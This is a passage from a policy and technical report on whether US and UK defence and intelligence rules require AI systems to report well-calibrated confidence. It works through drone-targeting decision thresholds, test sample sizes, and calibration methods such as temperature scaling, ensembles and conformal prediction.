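ICD 505 still appears to be in force, but two documents it relies on, NSM-25 and its companion, no longer apply. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed the directive three days before Trump took office, and ODNI later amended it to take account of Trump's orders against diversity programmes. It requires the agencies to adopt a risk framework that includes at least the practices in those two documents, and to carry out impact assessments consistent with them. The public text doesn't make clear whether the agencies must still follow those practices, though they may have kept them voluntarily. The directive's rules on disclosure,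 audits and repeated testing don't depend on NSM-25 and should be unaffected.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from January 2023. Gokmen (2026), in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*, reports that NSPM-11 instructs the defence secretary to update the policy and requires yearly reviews of AI guidance. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version yet. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. The British Ministry of Defence also does not appear to have replaced JSP 936, which it issued in November 2024.

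Congress last amended 50 U.S.C. 3334m in December 2025, through the defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress usually passes the next year's act in December, so the statute could soon change again.

### The American intelligence agencies

ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients of intelligence data, for example with a watermark, if the agency's AI produced or substantially influenced it. Agencies can omit the notice to protect an operation, their sources and methods, or security. The directive does not define "substantially", so analysts face the same question about thresholds that the British officials in the CETaS study raised.

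A watermark is useful, but it looks the same on the kinds of claims the model nearly always gets right as on those it gets wrong half the time. Once most reports carry a watermark, a reader can't use it to decide what to check.

Most of the other duties concern people inside the agencies. Each agency must register its models in a central inventory and audit them periodically for performance, and its own staff must be able to review and verify the results. If an agency waives one of the minimum practices for managing risk, it must tell the community's chief AI officer within three days. It must normally give 30 days' notice before changing its AI in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Users must learn how to give feedback on a system's performance, and they must be able to challenge or reject its findings. But they have no explicit right to see the audits, and it is hard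 to know when to challenge a finding without knowing how often similar ones have been wrong.

Agencies must also test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose. Whether this would catch a fault in the self-reports depends on what the testers count as performance. Suppose a supplier updates a translation model. The model translates 80% of the test sentences correctly both before and after the update, but its average confidence in its translations rises from 80% to 95%. A test of accuracy would find no shift. But an analyst who checks only translations with confidence below 90% would check fewer than before and miss more errors.

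The provision of ICD 505 that comes closest to regulating self-reports concerns ICD 203, which sets the standards analysts follow when they express likelihood and confidence. "When relevant", agencies must design and deploy AI so that their staff can follow those standards. But the analyst is still responsible for expressing uncertainty. A language model that gives no probabilities would arguably comply as long as the analyst could trace its claims to their sources, judge them and choose the right words to express uncertainty. This argument is less convincing for a classifier that scans thousands of images, because the analyst may have only the score to rely on. If that score is badly calibrated, the analyst could follow ICD 203 exactly and still mislead the reader.

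Most of the directive does not apply to AI that is free to the public, if the agency has not modified it and uses it lawfully on the same terms as everyone else.

The statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, mainly requires the Director of National Intelligence to write policies and review them every year. These policies must set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, which can include conditions for continuous monitoring, for retraining or retiring a model that performs badly, and for enforcing performance objectives in suppliers' contracts. They must also set minimum documentation requirements for AI that agencies buy, and standards for documenting synthetic data used in training.

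Congress made the statute more specific in December 2025. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official the Director picks, must now set standards for testing models in proportion to their risk. The standards must include benchmarks and methods for nine qualities, among them performance, transparency and trustworthiness. The U.S. Code lists machine translation, object detection and object recognition among the uses the standards must cover. Calibration is not one of the nine, though it could easily come under "performance" or "trustworthiness". The three uses named here would suit a calibration test, because testers can assemble examples with known answers.

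The same act requires the head of every intelligence agency to track how well the agency's AI performs, whether it was bought or built in-house. But Congress said that the new testing provisions would have no effect on departments or agencies outside the intelligence community, so the provisions do not cover most of the armed forces. For the Pentagon, the act provides for a team to write a common framework, due in mid-2027, for assessing AI models.

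### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 regulates the approval of weapons and says little about individual outputs. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before a unit can use them. The sponsor must show that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon later changes, for instance because it continues to learn, it must be tested again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

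Maven does not need this approval as long as a person selects each target and orders each strike. The best-known American rule on military AI therefore gives little protection to the officer with the yellow box on the screen, although a wrong label from Maven could be as deadly as one in an autonomous weapon.

The directive does contain something similar to abstention. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its designers could implement part of this with a self-assessment that stops the weapon when the estimated probability of having found the right target falls below a set level. The safeguard would then depend on how well calibrated that estimate is. With the level set at 80%, a weapon controlled by the program that stated 90% confidence and was right a quarter of the time would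 not have stopped. The directive leaves the choice of method to the designers. It does require the controls to give operators clear feedback on the system's status, but "status" could mean only that the weapon is switched on and tracking something.

### The British Ministry of Defence

JSP 936 covers many uses of AI, including software that suggests courses of action and object recognition in surveillance, but not low-risk uses of ordinary office tools. It binds the ministry's intelligence staff, but not MI6 or GCHQ, which answer to the Foreign Secretary.

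Any document or image that AI helped to produce must be labelled as such. For high-risk products, the person who owns the risk of the decision should be able to find out how engineers developed, used and tested the AI. If the AI advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of the same information to make clear how much the AI is influencing the decision.

Project teams must set performance targets for the conditions in which they will use the AI, and show that it meets those targets. The evidence must be stronger where failure would be more serious. Testers must use data separate from the developers' data and include cases at the edges of the intended conditions. Evaluation must continue after the system enters service. Where AI replaces people, the team can aim for the AI to perform at least as well as they did. That comparison needs a record of how well the people performed,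 which most intelligence organisations have never compiled.

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain why a system reached a particular decision, but says thorough testing can still establish the overall level of risk. This is reasonable for someone who has to approve a system, but less helpful to an officer with one doubtful label, who would learn only how the system performs on average.

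On model design, JSP 936 states that all models should be transparent, explain their output appropriately and "provide measures of uncertainty that are understandable to the various stakeholders". Different readers may need different versions of these measures, similar to the layers the CETaS study proposed for ministers and technical staff. Of the four sets of rules, only JSP 936 plainly calls for models to report their own uncertainty.

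The request is limited because it uses "should", whereas the rules on performance targets use "must". It can also be met by a measure that is easy to understand but wrong. A system that reports "I am 90% sure" would satisfy it even if answers with that label were right only one time in four. JSP 936 mentions calibration elsewhere, but there the users have to calibrate their own trust in the system, with the help of training. They can do this only if the training includes the system's mistakes, or if someone has checked the system's figures for them.

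### Speed and the capacity to test

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy, often called the AI Acceleration Strategy. It aims to put frontier models, meaning those among the most capable available, into use in the department within 30 days of their public release. It also lets officials waive testing rules that are not set by statute. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that the strategy makes "objectivity" a main criterion for buying models. The department is also to use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications, and to measure how new AI affects its missions.

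Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in a speech at SpaceX that month. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes him as saying that the danger of moving too slowly will "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He called staffing and committee cycles that take months or years unacceptable.

Delaying the release of a better model can itself reduce reliability. If the model in service is right 80% of the time and its successor would be right 90% of the time, each month of delay results in twice as many errors as the successor would make. Long tests can also produce results for a model that is no longer in use.

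But a calibration record applies to only one version of a model. If testers have found that the old model is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, they can't be sure the same is true of the new model. Each replacement therefore leaves the analyst without a calibration record for the model in use, and replacements could be frequent under the 30-day target.

Could testers recheck the figures within 30 days? Running the model is the quick part. The difficulty is having enough questions with known answers. If a model states 80% on n test answers and is truly right 80% of the time, the share that testers observe will usually fall within this distance of 80%:

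1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 answers and about 2 with 1,600. Testers need that many answers for each confidence level they want to check in each setting, such as desert or snow. A team could do the work in days if it had prepared the questions in advance, but would probably miss the deadline if it had to collect and label new satellite images.

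The Pentagon and ODNI began seeking an evaluation harness and benchmarks in March 2026. A harness is software that runs every model on the same tasks and scores the answers in the same way, and the benchmarks are those tasks. Neither organisation appears to have announced a finished harness or published results from one. To measure calibration, a harness has to store the probability the model gave each answer and whether the answer was right. If it stores only the scores, it can rank models by accuracy but can't show whether an officer should trust a stated probability of 80%.

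Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon's ability to test is not keeping up. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about half the staff of the office that oversees operational tests of weapons. That December, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO found that the department's testing policies were not fully consistent with good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly, and made 13 recommendations. Purchasing can also make testing harder, because testers have no agreed target if an agency has not set specific requirements for the AI it buys. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which covers the whole federal government, describes cases where suppliers offered AI to agencies that had set no such requirements.

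Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern in a letter on 21 September 2026 that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

The Pentagon's approach to "responsible AI" is based on the idea that people adopt a system faster when they have good reason to trust it, so testing doesn't always conflict with speed.

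### What the October 2026 GAO review found

GAO examined how far the Pentagon follows its 2020 principles for responsible AI. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued a memo with six tenets for carrying out the principles, and a 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks. DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* lists the tenets as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, the responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce.

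The tenet on warfighter trust in the Pentagon's 2021 memo is relevant to self-reports because it calls for a testing framework that includes "algorithm confidence metrics", along with real-time monitoring and user feedback. The memo does not specify how accurate the confidence figures have to be. Its authority is also weak. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that it is "not a department instruction", but something the department has signalled that people should implement.

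GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included software to identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the responsible-AI tenets.
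- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said that someone would.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

The first result is less alarming than it may sound, because some of the projects were at an early stage and most respondents reported at least initial steps to apply the tenets. It still matters, because writing an optional principle into project requirements obliges the supplier to deliver it. The second result matters for calibration because conditions change after deployment. Unless someone compares the outputs with what turns out to be true, nobody will notice when outputs given 80% confidence are right only 50% of the time.

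Ten projects can't represent the whole department, as GAO acknowledges. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. The survey also took place before the AI Acceleration Strategy, so it doesn't measure the strategy's effects.

The review also found problems in the central office. The division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks remained incomplete. A council where different parts of the department discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority, Military Times reports. During the gap, four of the ten parts surveyed had problems that more collaboration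 could have eased.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, about who is responsible for AI work and how to identify the AI workforce.

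### Is there a standard for calibration?

All four sets of rules require systems to perform well, but none sets a limit on calibration error or names a measure such as ECE or the Brier score. JSP 936 recommends confidence figures but does not require them. The Pentagon's 2021 memo also treats them as important, but it is not binding. Classified guidance or individual contracts may go further.

Requiring accuracy doesn't ensure that a system reports its reliability well. Systems A, B and C from earlier would all pass a test with a 70% accuracy target, but only System B's figures were both well calibrated and useful for deciding which labels to check.

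A project team could close the gap by setting a separate performance target for the confidence figure. The rules do not prevent this, and the wording of 50 U.S.C. 3334m and JSP 936 is broad enough to support requiring it. But the team would have to think of it, and the GAO survey suggests that teams do not reliably turn even the published tenets into requirements.

How much calibration error is acceptable depends on the decision, which is a good reason not to set the same limit in all the rules. An error of ten percentage points might make no difference to an analyst choosing which intercept to read first, but matter a great deal to an officer deciding whether to strike. A rule could instead require testers to measure calibration in the conditions where a unit will use the system, and to report the result to everyone who sees the system's confidence figures. Each user would then have to work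 out how much error their own decision can tolerate.

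## How accurate must a reported probability be for a given decision?

A reported probability affects the outcome only through the action it leads to, so calibration error matters more for some decisions than for others. If an officer would do the same thing at 80% as at 90%, reporting one figure instead of the other does not change the outcome.

Canal and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, use this idea to design self-assessments. One of their examples is an imaginary surveillance drone that looks for enemy vehicles. For each vehicle it sees, software on board decides whether to follow it or to keep scanning the area. Their framework starts from the prediction and the self-assessment, which here are the AI's label for the vehicle (friendly military, adversary military or civilian) and the probability it gives to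 each label. It adds three more parts:

- The decision policy is the rule that turns these outputs into an action.
- The cost function puts a cost on every combination of true category and action.
- The expected cost is the average cost over all the vehicles the drone is likely to meet. The designer's aim is to make it as low as possible.

| True category | Cost of following | Cost of scanning |
|---|---|---|
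| Friendly military | 50 | 0 |
| Adversary military | 0 | 100 |
| Civilian | 75 | 0 |

The penalties are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. Following a friendly vehicle wastes resources, following a civilian is worse, and missing an adversary counts as a failed mission.

### The decision threshold

If the drone has ruled out a friendly vehicle, the vehicle is an adversary with probability p or a civilian with probability 1 − p. Following it has an expected cost of 75(1 − p), and scanning has an expected cost of 100p. Following is the better choice when

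100p > 75(1 − p), or p > 75/175 ≈ 43%

This 43% is the decision threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the best threshold for a well-calibrated system depends only on the relative harm of the two errors. It equals the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which testers implicitly assume when they judge a system by accuracy alone.

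Because the drone's threshold is below 50%, it should follow some vehicles that are probably civilian. At p = 45%, the most likely label is "civilian", but the average loss is 41.25 for following and 45 for scanning. A drone that acted only on the label would scan when it should follow.

At a reported probability of 50%, the expected loss is 37.5 for following and 50 for scanning, so the drone follows. If the true probability is 40%, scanning would have been better, with an expected loss of 40 rather than 45. The table shows how much this error and some others would increase the expected loss.

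| Reported probability | True probability | Drone's action | Better action | Extra cost per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | follow | follow | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | follow | follow | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | follow | scan | 5 |
| 40% | 45% | scan | follow | 3.75 |
| 90% | 25% | follow | scan | 31.25 |

An error in a reported probability matters only if the reported and true figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so an error of 40 percentage points can be harmless when an error of five is not. When an error does lead to the wrong action, the added loss is 175 times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, however far off the reported figure is.

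Canal and colleagues conclude that a confidence figure has to be well calibrated only in a small range around the threshold. This is right as long as errors elsewhere are too small to cross the threshold. The last row of the table uses the rough figures for the Air Force's target-recognition program. Neither figure is close to the 43% threshold, yet this error is the most harmful in the table. A wrong choice does little harm when the true probability is very close to the threshold, because the two actions are then almost equally good.

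An experiment with a simulated robot arm found that large errors in probability can have small effects on decisions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, trained a small language model to predict what would happen when the arm pushed a cube past a protected object. The arm made the push only if the predicted probability of an accident was below a threshold. After a further round of training, the model assigned 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulated situation. With the threshold unchanged, the arm skipped some safe pushes, and the average loss per decision was about 3% of the value of a successful push. In a version without the physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points were still misplaced, but the average loss fell below 1%. Choosing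 a new threshold also recovered the loss, though this required knowing the true outcomes.

### More categories, more actions and verbal reports

The 43% threshold applies only when the other possibility is a civilian vehicle. If the other possibility is a friendly vehicle, following it by mistake does less harm, and the threshold falls to 50/150, or 33%. At a 40% probability of an adversary, the drone should therefore follow if the remaining 60% is assigned to "friendly" and scan if it is assigned to "civilian". A single confidence figure can't distinguish these cases, so the drone's software needs the probabilities of all three categories.

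Accuracy can matter less when there are more actions to choose from. In another example from Canal and colleagues, an official at a disaster site decides whether to leave a person alone, send medics or order an evacuation. The person is either healthy or in need of immediate care. Given the losses assumed in the example, the best choice is to do nothing if the probability of serious injury is below 24%, evacuate if it is above 93%, and send medics if it is in between. The official would therefore send medics whether the probability was 30% or 90%. An easy middle option, such as taking a second look at a vehicle, could likewise make a rough estimate good enough for an officer.

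Words with fixed ranges can be too coarse for a decision. The 43% threshold falls inside the American "unlikely" band, which runs from 20% to 45%. An analyst who reports that a vehicle is "unlikely" to be an adversary could mean 25%, in which case the drone should scan, or 44%, in which case it should follow. The British term "realistic possibility", which starts at about 40%, has the same problem. A number would settle the choice, as would a statement that the probability is above or below the threshold, but the analyst can make that statement only if they know the threshold.

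### Measuring calibration where it matters

An ordinary calibration test can miss errors at the threshold. In an extreme case, 43% of vehicles are adversaries and the rest are civilians, and the drone's AI reports a 42% probability of "adversary" for every adversary and 44% for every civilian. A tester who puts all these reports in one bin from 40% to 50% will find almost perfect calibration, with an average report of 43.1% and a true frequency of 43%. But because the threshold for following a vehicle lies between 42% and 44%, the drone will scan past every adversary and follow every civilian.

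*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and proposes a measure that would catch this, called "Cutoff Calibration Error". For every possible interval of reported probabilities, including the one that starts at the user's threshold, it multiplies the gap between the average report and the true frequency by the share of cases in the interval. The error is the largest result. In the example, the interval above 43% contains the 57% of vehicles that are civilian. The AI gives them all a 44% probability of being adversaries and none are, so the error is at least 0.57 × 0.44, or 0.25.

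ECE can also protect the user if the tester measures it separately at each exact value the system reports. But a system that can report any number between 0 and 1 may never report the same one twice, and a tester can't calculate a frequency from one case. Rossellini and colleagues show that testers often cannot estimate this exact form of ECE reliably from data, whereas they can estimate Cutoff Calibration Error. However, Cutoff Calibration Error relies on the user following a sensible rule, such as acting whenever the probability is high enough.

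### Decision calibration

A commander who relies on a system's probabilities wants to know that acting on them is the best policy, and also what it will cost. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, designed a form of calibration that provides both. A system has "decision calibration" for a set of users if, for each user's costs and decision rule,

average cost expected from the reported probabilities = average cost incurred

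Suppose the drone encounters 1,000 vehicles, each either an adversary or a civilian, and reports a 50% probability of "adversary" for each. It follows them all, with an expected total loss of 37,500. If only 40% are adversaries, the actual loss is 45,000, so the system isn't decision-calibrated for this commander. The commander has chosen the wrong action and underestimated the harm to civilians.

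Requiring every probability to be correct would mean checking every combination of probabilities, and the data needed for that grows exponentially with the number of categories. Decision calibration needs much less data when the user has only a few actions, because it checks only for errors that could affect the choice between them.

Decision calibration also helps explain what the usual tests miss. Zhao and colleagues prove that calibrating only the top label's probability is enough for a user who either accepts the label or says "I don't know", and for whom all wrong labels are equally bad. The drone's costs depend on which wrong label it gets, so a classifier could pass the usual test of top-label calibration and still mislead the drone.

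Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories, for a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before they adjusted the classifier's probabilities, the hospital's actual costs were generally much higher than the costs estimated from those probabilities. Afterwards the two almost matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a more accurate cost estimate. The method still helped with 1,000 categories of everyday images, but less, and it can require a lot of computation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that exact decision calibration is computationally inefficient, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximation.

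The guarantee covers averages over many cases, so a commander can't use it to promise that any one decision will be right. It also assumes that the user always takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the reported probabilities. Canal and colleagues recommend the method for the drone because its software can follow this rule exactly, but they think it highly unlikely that people do.

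*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to more cautious users. Such a user knows only that the system is decision-calibrated, and prepares for the worst true probabilities consistent with that. The paper proves that this user should still act as if the reported probabilities were correct. However, the user is cautious only about whether the probabilities are right, and still wants the lowest average loss.

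Some commanders care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about the average. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that they can rely on a set of categories that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability, and pick the action whose worst result within that set is least bad. If the drone puts "adversary" at 10% and "civilian" at 90%, the set has to include both. The worst result is then 100 for scanning and 75 for following, so the drone should follow. A commander who minimised the average cost would scan, because scanning averages 10 and following averages 67.5. With the same cost table, avoiding the worst outcome lowers the probability of "adversary" above which the drone should follow from 43% to 5%.

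### How many test cases does it take?

Before relying on a system's reports, an officer needs evidence that they are accurate enough. If a system is right in 90 of 100 test cases where it reported 90%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, at a 95% confidence level. This is more than enough evidence for the drone decision, because the whole range is far above the 43% threshold. Even nine right out of ten would be enough. If testers instead found that 50% of the vehicles in some group were adversaries, they would need about 190 cases to be confident that the true figure was above the threshold. If they found 45%, they would need about 2,070. They might reasonably decide not to test that many, because a true figure of 42% would mean an extra loss of only 1.5 per vehicle.

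Checking is harder when the threshold is very high. A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target should strike only if a correct identification is more than 99% likely. Testers then have to show that fewer than 1% of the reports that would lead to a strike are wrong. If the error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of no errors in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Testers therefore need about 300 trials without an error to rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

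As a rule of thumb, n error-free trials rule out an error rate above 3/n. Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, gives 29 error-free trials for a 10% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion runs.

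Each failure adds to the number of trials needed. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI controllers for simulated robots, gives 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. Even a system that makes an error only once in 200 trials on average, well within a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error, so a tester who plans for exactly 300 will usually need to run more.

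Testers can run fewer trials if they accept weaker evidence. In an example from STAT T&E COE (2013), which advises American defence programmes on test design, a drone must average at least 100 flight hours between failures. Its testers fly it for 300 hours and pass it if it fails no more than once. This gives 80% confidence, meaning a drone that averaged exactly 100 hours would have about a one-in-five chance of passing. At the same confidence level, about 160 error-free trials would be enough for the 1% limit. Whether a one-in-five chance of approving an unreliable system is acceptable depends on what the system will do.

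These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Three hundred video frames of the same lorry are closer to one trial than to 300. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that a team's existing test cases often do not match the expected mix of operating conditions, so a team with thousands of images may still have too few useful ones.

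### Unknown costs and rare events

The most obvious objection to this approach is that nobody knows the costs. Canal and colleagues accept that a cost table is hard to design and want an expert in the field to do it. They also acknowledge that all the methods they know of for tuning a self-assessment to a decision require known costs. They suggest that a system could learn from the costs of its past decisions, or that engineers could infer the costs from people's preferences between actions. Learning from past decisions is difficult in war, where the consequences of an attack may be disputed for years or never established. Inferring costs from preferences is more practical. An engineer could ask commanders whether they would follow a vehicle with a 30% chance of being an adversary, then 40%, and so on, until the answer changed.

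But commanders may give different answers, and the relative harm of following a civilian and missing an enemy is as much a political question as a technical one, so experts have no special authority to settle it. Flores and colleagues propose evaluating systems over a range of plausible thresholds, using a version of the Brier score that ignores thresholds outside that range. The same idea can help with individual decisions. Suppose ministers agree to rate the harm of missing an enemy at 100, but their ratings for following a civilian range from 50 to 300. Their thresholds then range from 33% to 75%. They would all follow at 80% and all scan at 20%, and would disagree only when the reported probability is between 33% and 75%.

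This is less helpful if some people refuse to make the trade. Srivastava allows for prohibitions that no benefit can outweigh, and such a prohibition doesn't give a threshold. Someone still has to decide how often the system may violate it by mistake, since no test can show that it never will. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that regulators should set the acceptable failure rate publicly and before testing. Anyone can then calculate how many trials it requires. Setting the rate in advance also makes it harder to choose a limit that the system has already met.

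Users who weigh outcomes differently may also share a system. Canal and colleagues propose tuning its self-assessments to suit the whole range of likely users, but the method they cite for this, decision calibration, assumes that all users are ideally rational. The differences between users are a good reason for a system to report probabilities rather than just "follow" or "scan", because each user can then apply their own threshold.

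Reliability is harder to test for rare events because there may be few past cases. Canal and colleagues suggest active learning, in which experts label only the most informative new cases. For the drone, these would often be vehicles with a reported probability close to 43%. This would save the experts' time, but it can't produce examples of an event that has hardly ever happened. If a warning system has handled only ten confirmed cases and been right about all of them, its error rate could still be as high as 26%. That record is good enough for a decision with a threshold of 43%, but not for one with a threshold of 99%, even if the system reports 99% every time.

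## How can an AI system estimate its own reliability?

A person or program applying a threshold such as the drone's 43% needs a probability to compare with it. Some methods of estimating that probability reuse scores the system already computes, while others run the system several times or add a second model that predicts its mistakes. Almost all need cases with known answers at some stage, because no one can tell from the system's internals alone how often an answer scored 0.8 is correct.

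### Classifier scores and temperature scaling

A target classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of category k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier gives a picture logits of 2.77 for launcher, 1.10 for lorry and 0 for bus. Their exponentials are about 16, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%.

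The probabilities that neural networks give for their answers are often too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same set of images. The deeper network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the smaller one. This is probably because a network's training score improves as it puts more probability on the right category. Once it labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can improve that score only by making its probabilities more extreme. It then gives similarly extreme probabilities to new images, on which it makes more mistakes.

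Engineers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax step:

probability of category k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

With T = 2, the three exponentials become 4, 1.73 and 1, and the probability of "launcher" falls from 80% to 59%. Engineers choose T by searching for the value that best fits the true labels of pictures the network did not train on. The search takes a fraction of a second. Dividing by T never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. On the 110-layer network, this adjustment cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

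But a single T can correct only an overall bias. If a classifier's figures are too high over snow and too low over desert, the T that best fits a mixture of the two will leave both wrong. The method also assumes that the labelled pictures come from the same distribution as the ones the classifier will process in use.

An engineer can also sort the scores into bins and replace each score with the share of correct answers in its bin, which would turn System C into System B. When there are several categories, this can change which label has the highest score and so lower accuracy.

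Engineers can also choose T to suit a decision. For the official at the disaster site, Canal and colleagues would pick the T that leads to decisions with the smallest losses, even if another value gave a smaller calibration error. That requires a model of how the official reacts to each figure, which engineers might fit to records of past decisions.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately on the same task, usually from different random starting values. Each network assesses the picture, and the system reports the average of their probabilities.

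The spread around that average is also informative. Suppose four networks assess two pictures. For the first, each gives "launcher" a probability of 50%, and for the second, two give 98% and two give 2%. The average is 50% both times, but the reasons for doubt are probably different. The first picture may be ambiguous, perhaps because a tarpaulin covers the vehicle, and all four networks have learned that such shapes are launchers about half the time. For the second picture, the training images didn't determine the answer, so the networks learned different ones. More training images could resolve the second kind of doubt but not the first, and a system that displays only the average doesn't show which kind is present.

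Four networks take four times as much computation to train and run as one, which may be too much for the computer on a small drone. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it uses only one network. Engineers randomly switch off some of the network's units during both training and use. They run the network on each picture many times and treat the varying outputs like those of an ensemble.

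Both methods fail when all the networks, or all the runs, make the same mistake. If every launcher in the training images stood on sand, four networks could all learn to treat sand as a sign of a launcher and then agree on a wrong answer. The benefit over a single network is also uncertain. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, cite comparisons in which more elaborate methods did not consistently beat one network's plain confidence score.

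### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input resembles the training data, which softmax scores do not measure. It may do this by calculating the distance between the network's internal representations of the input and of the training examples. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, the system warns the user or abstains.

The simplest detector flags any picture whose highest softmax probability is below a cut-off, so it needs no extra model. Canal and colleagues report evidence that this method performs well compared with more complicated ones. But it misses unfamiliar pictures that get a high probability, as happened in the Air Force test.

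A designer also has to decide which differences the detector should look for, because a detector built for one kind may miss the others. Snow on a launcher changes the appearance of a familiar category, whereas a fishing boat belongs to none of the classifier's categories. The mix of vehicles can also change. If launchers become ten times rarer, the classifier's old probabilities will be wrong, but a detector that examines one picture at a time cannot detect this because no single picture looks unusual.

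A warning that a picture is unfamiliar means that the probability beside the label has little evidence behind it, but the officer cannot tell from the warning how likely the label is to be right. Some methods try to combine familiarity and probability. One of them, ALICE, uses a calibrated probability and a measure of distance from the training data to produce a single estimate of the model's competence on that picture.

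### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of categories and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. It works with any classifier that gives scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect n labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. This is the calibration set.
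2. For each case, compute a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right category. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, output every category whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are 99 labelled pictures and the user accepts an error rate of 10%. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.87, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 13%. For the picture with 80% for launcher, 15% for lorry and 5% for bus, the set is "launcher or lorry". For a clearer picture with 95% for launcher, the set is "launcher" alone.

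If the new picture comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right category. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, but the sets will then be large and of little use to the officer.

The 90% is an average over all cases and all the calibration sets the testers could have collected. With any one calibration set, the true figure will be somewhat higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually keeps the true figure between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, the same calculation gives a range of about 83% to 95%.

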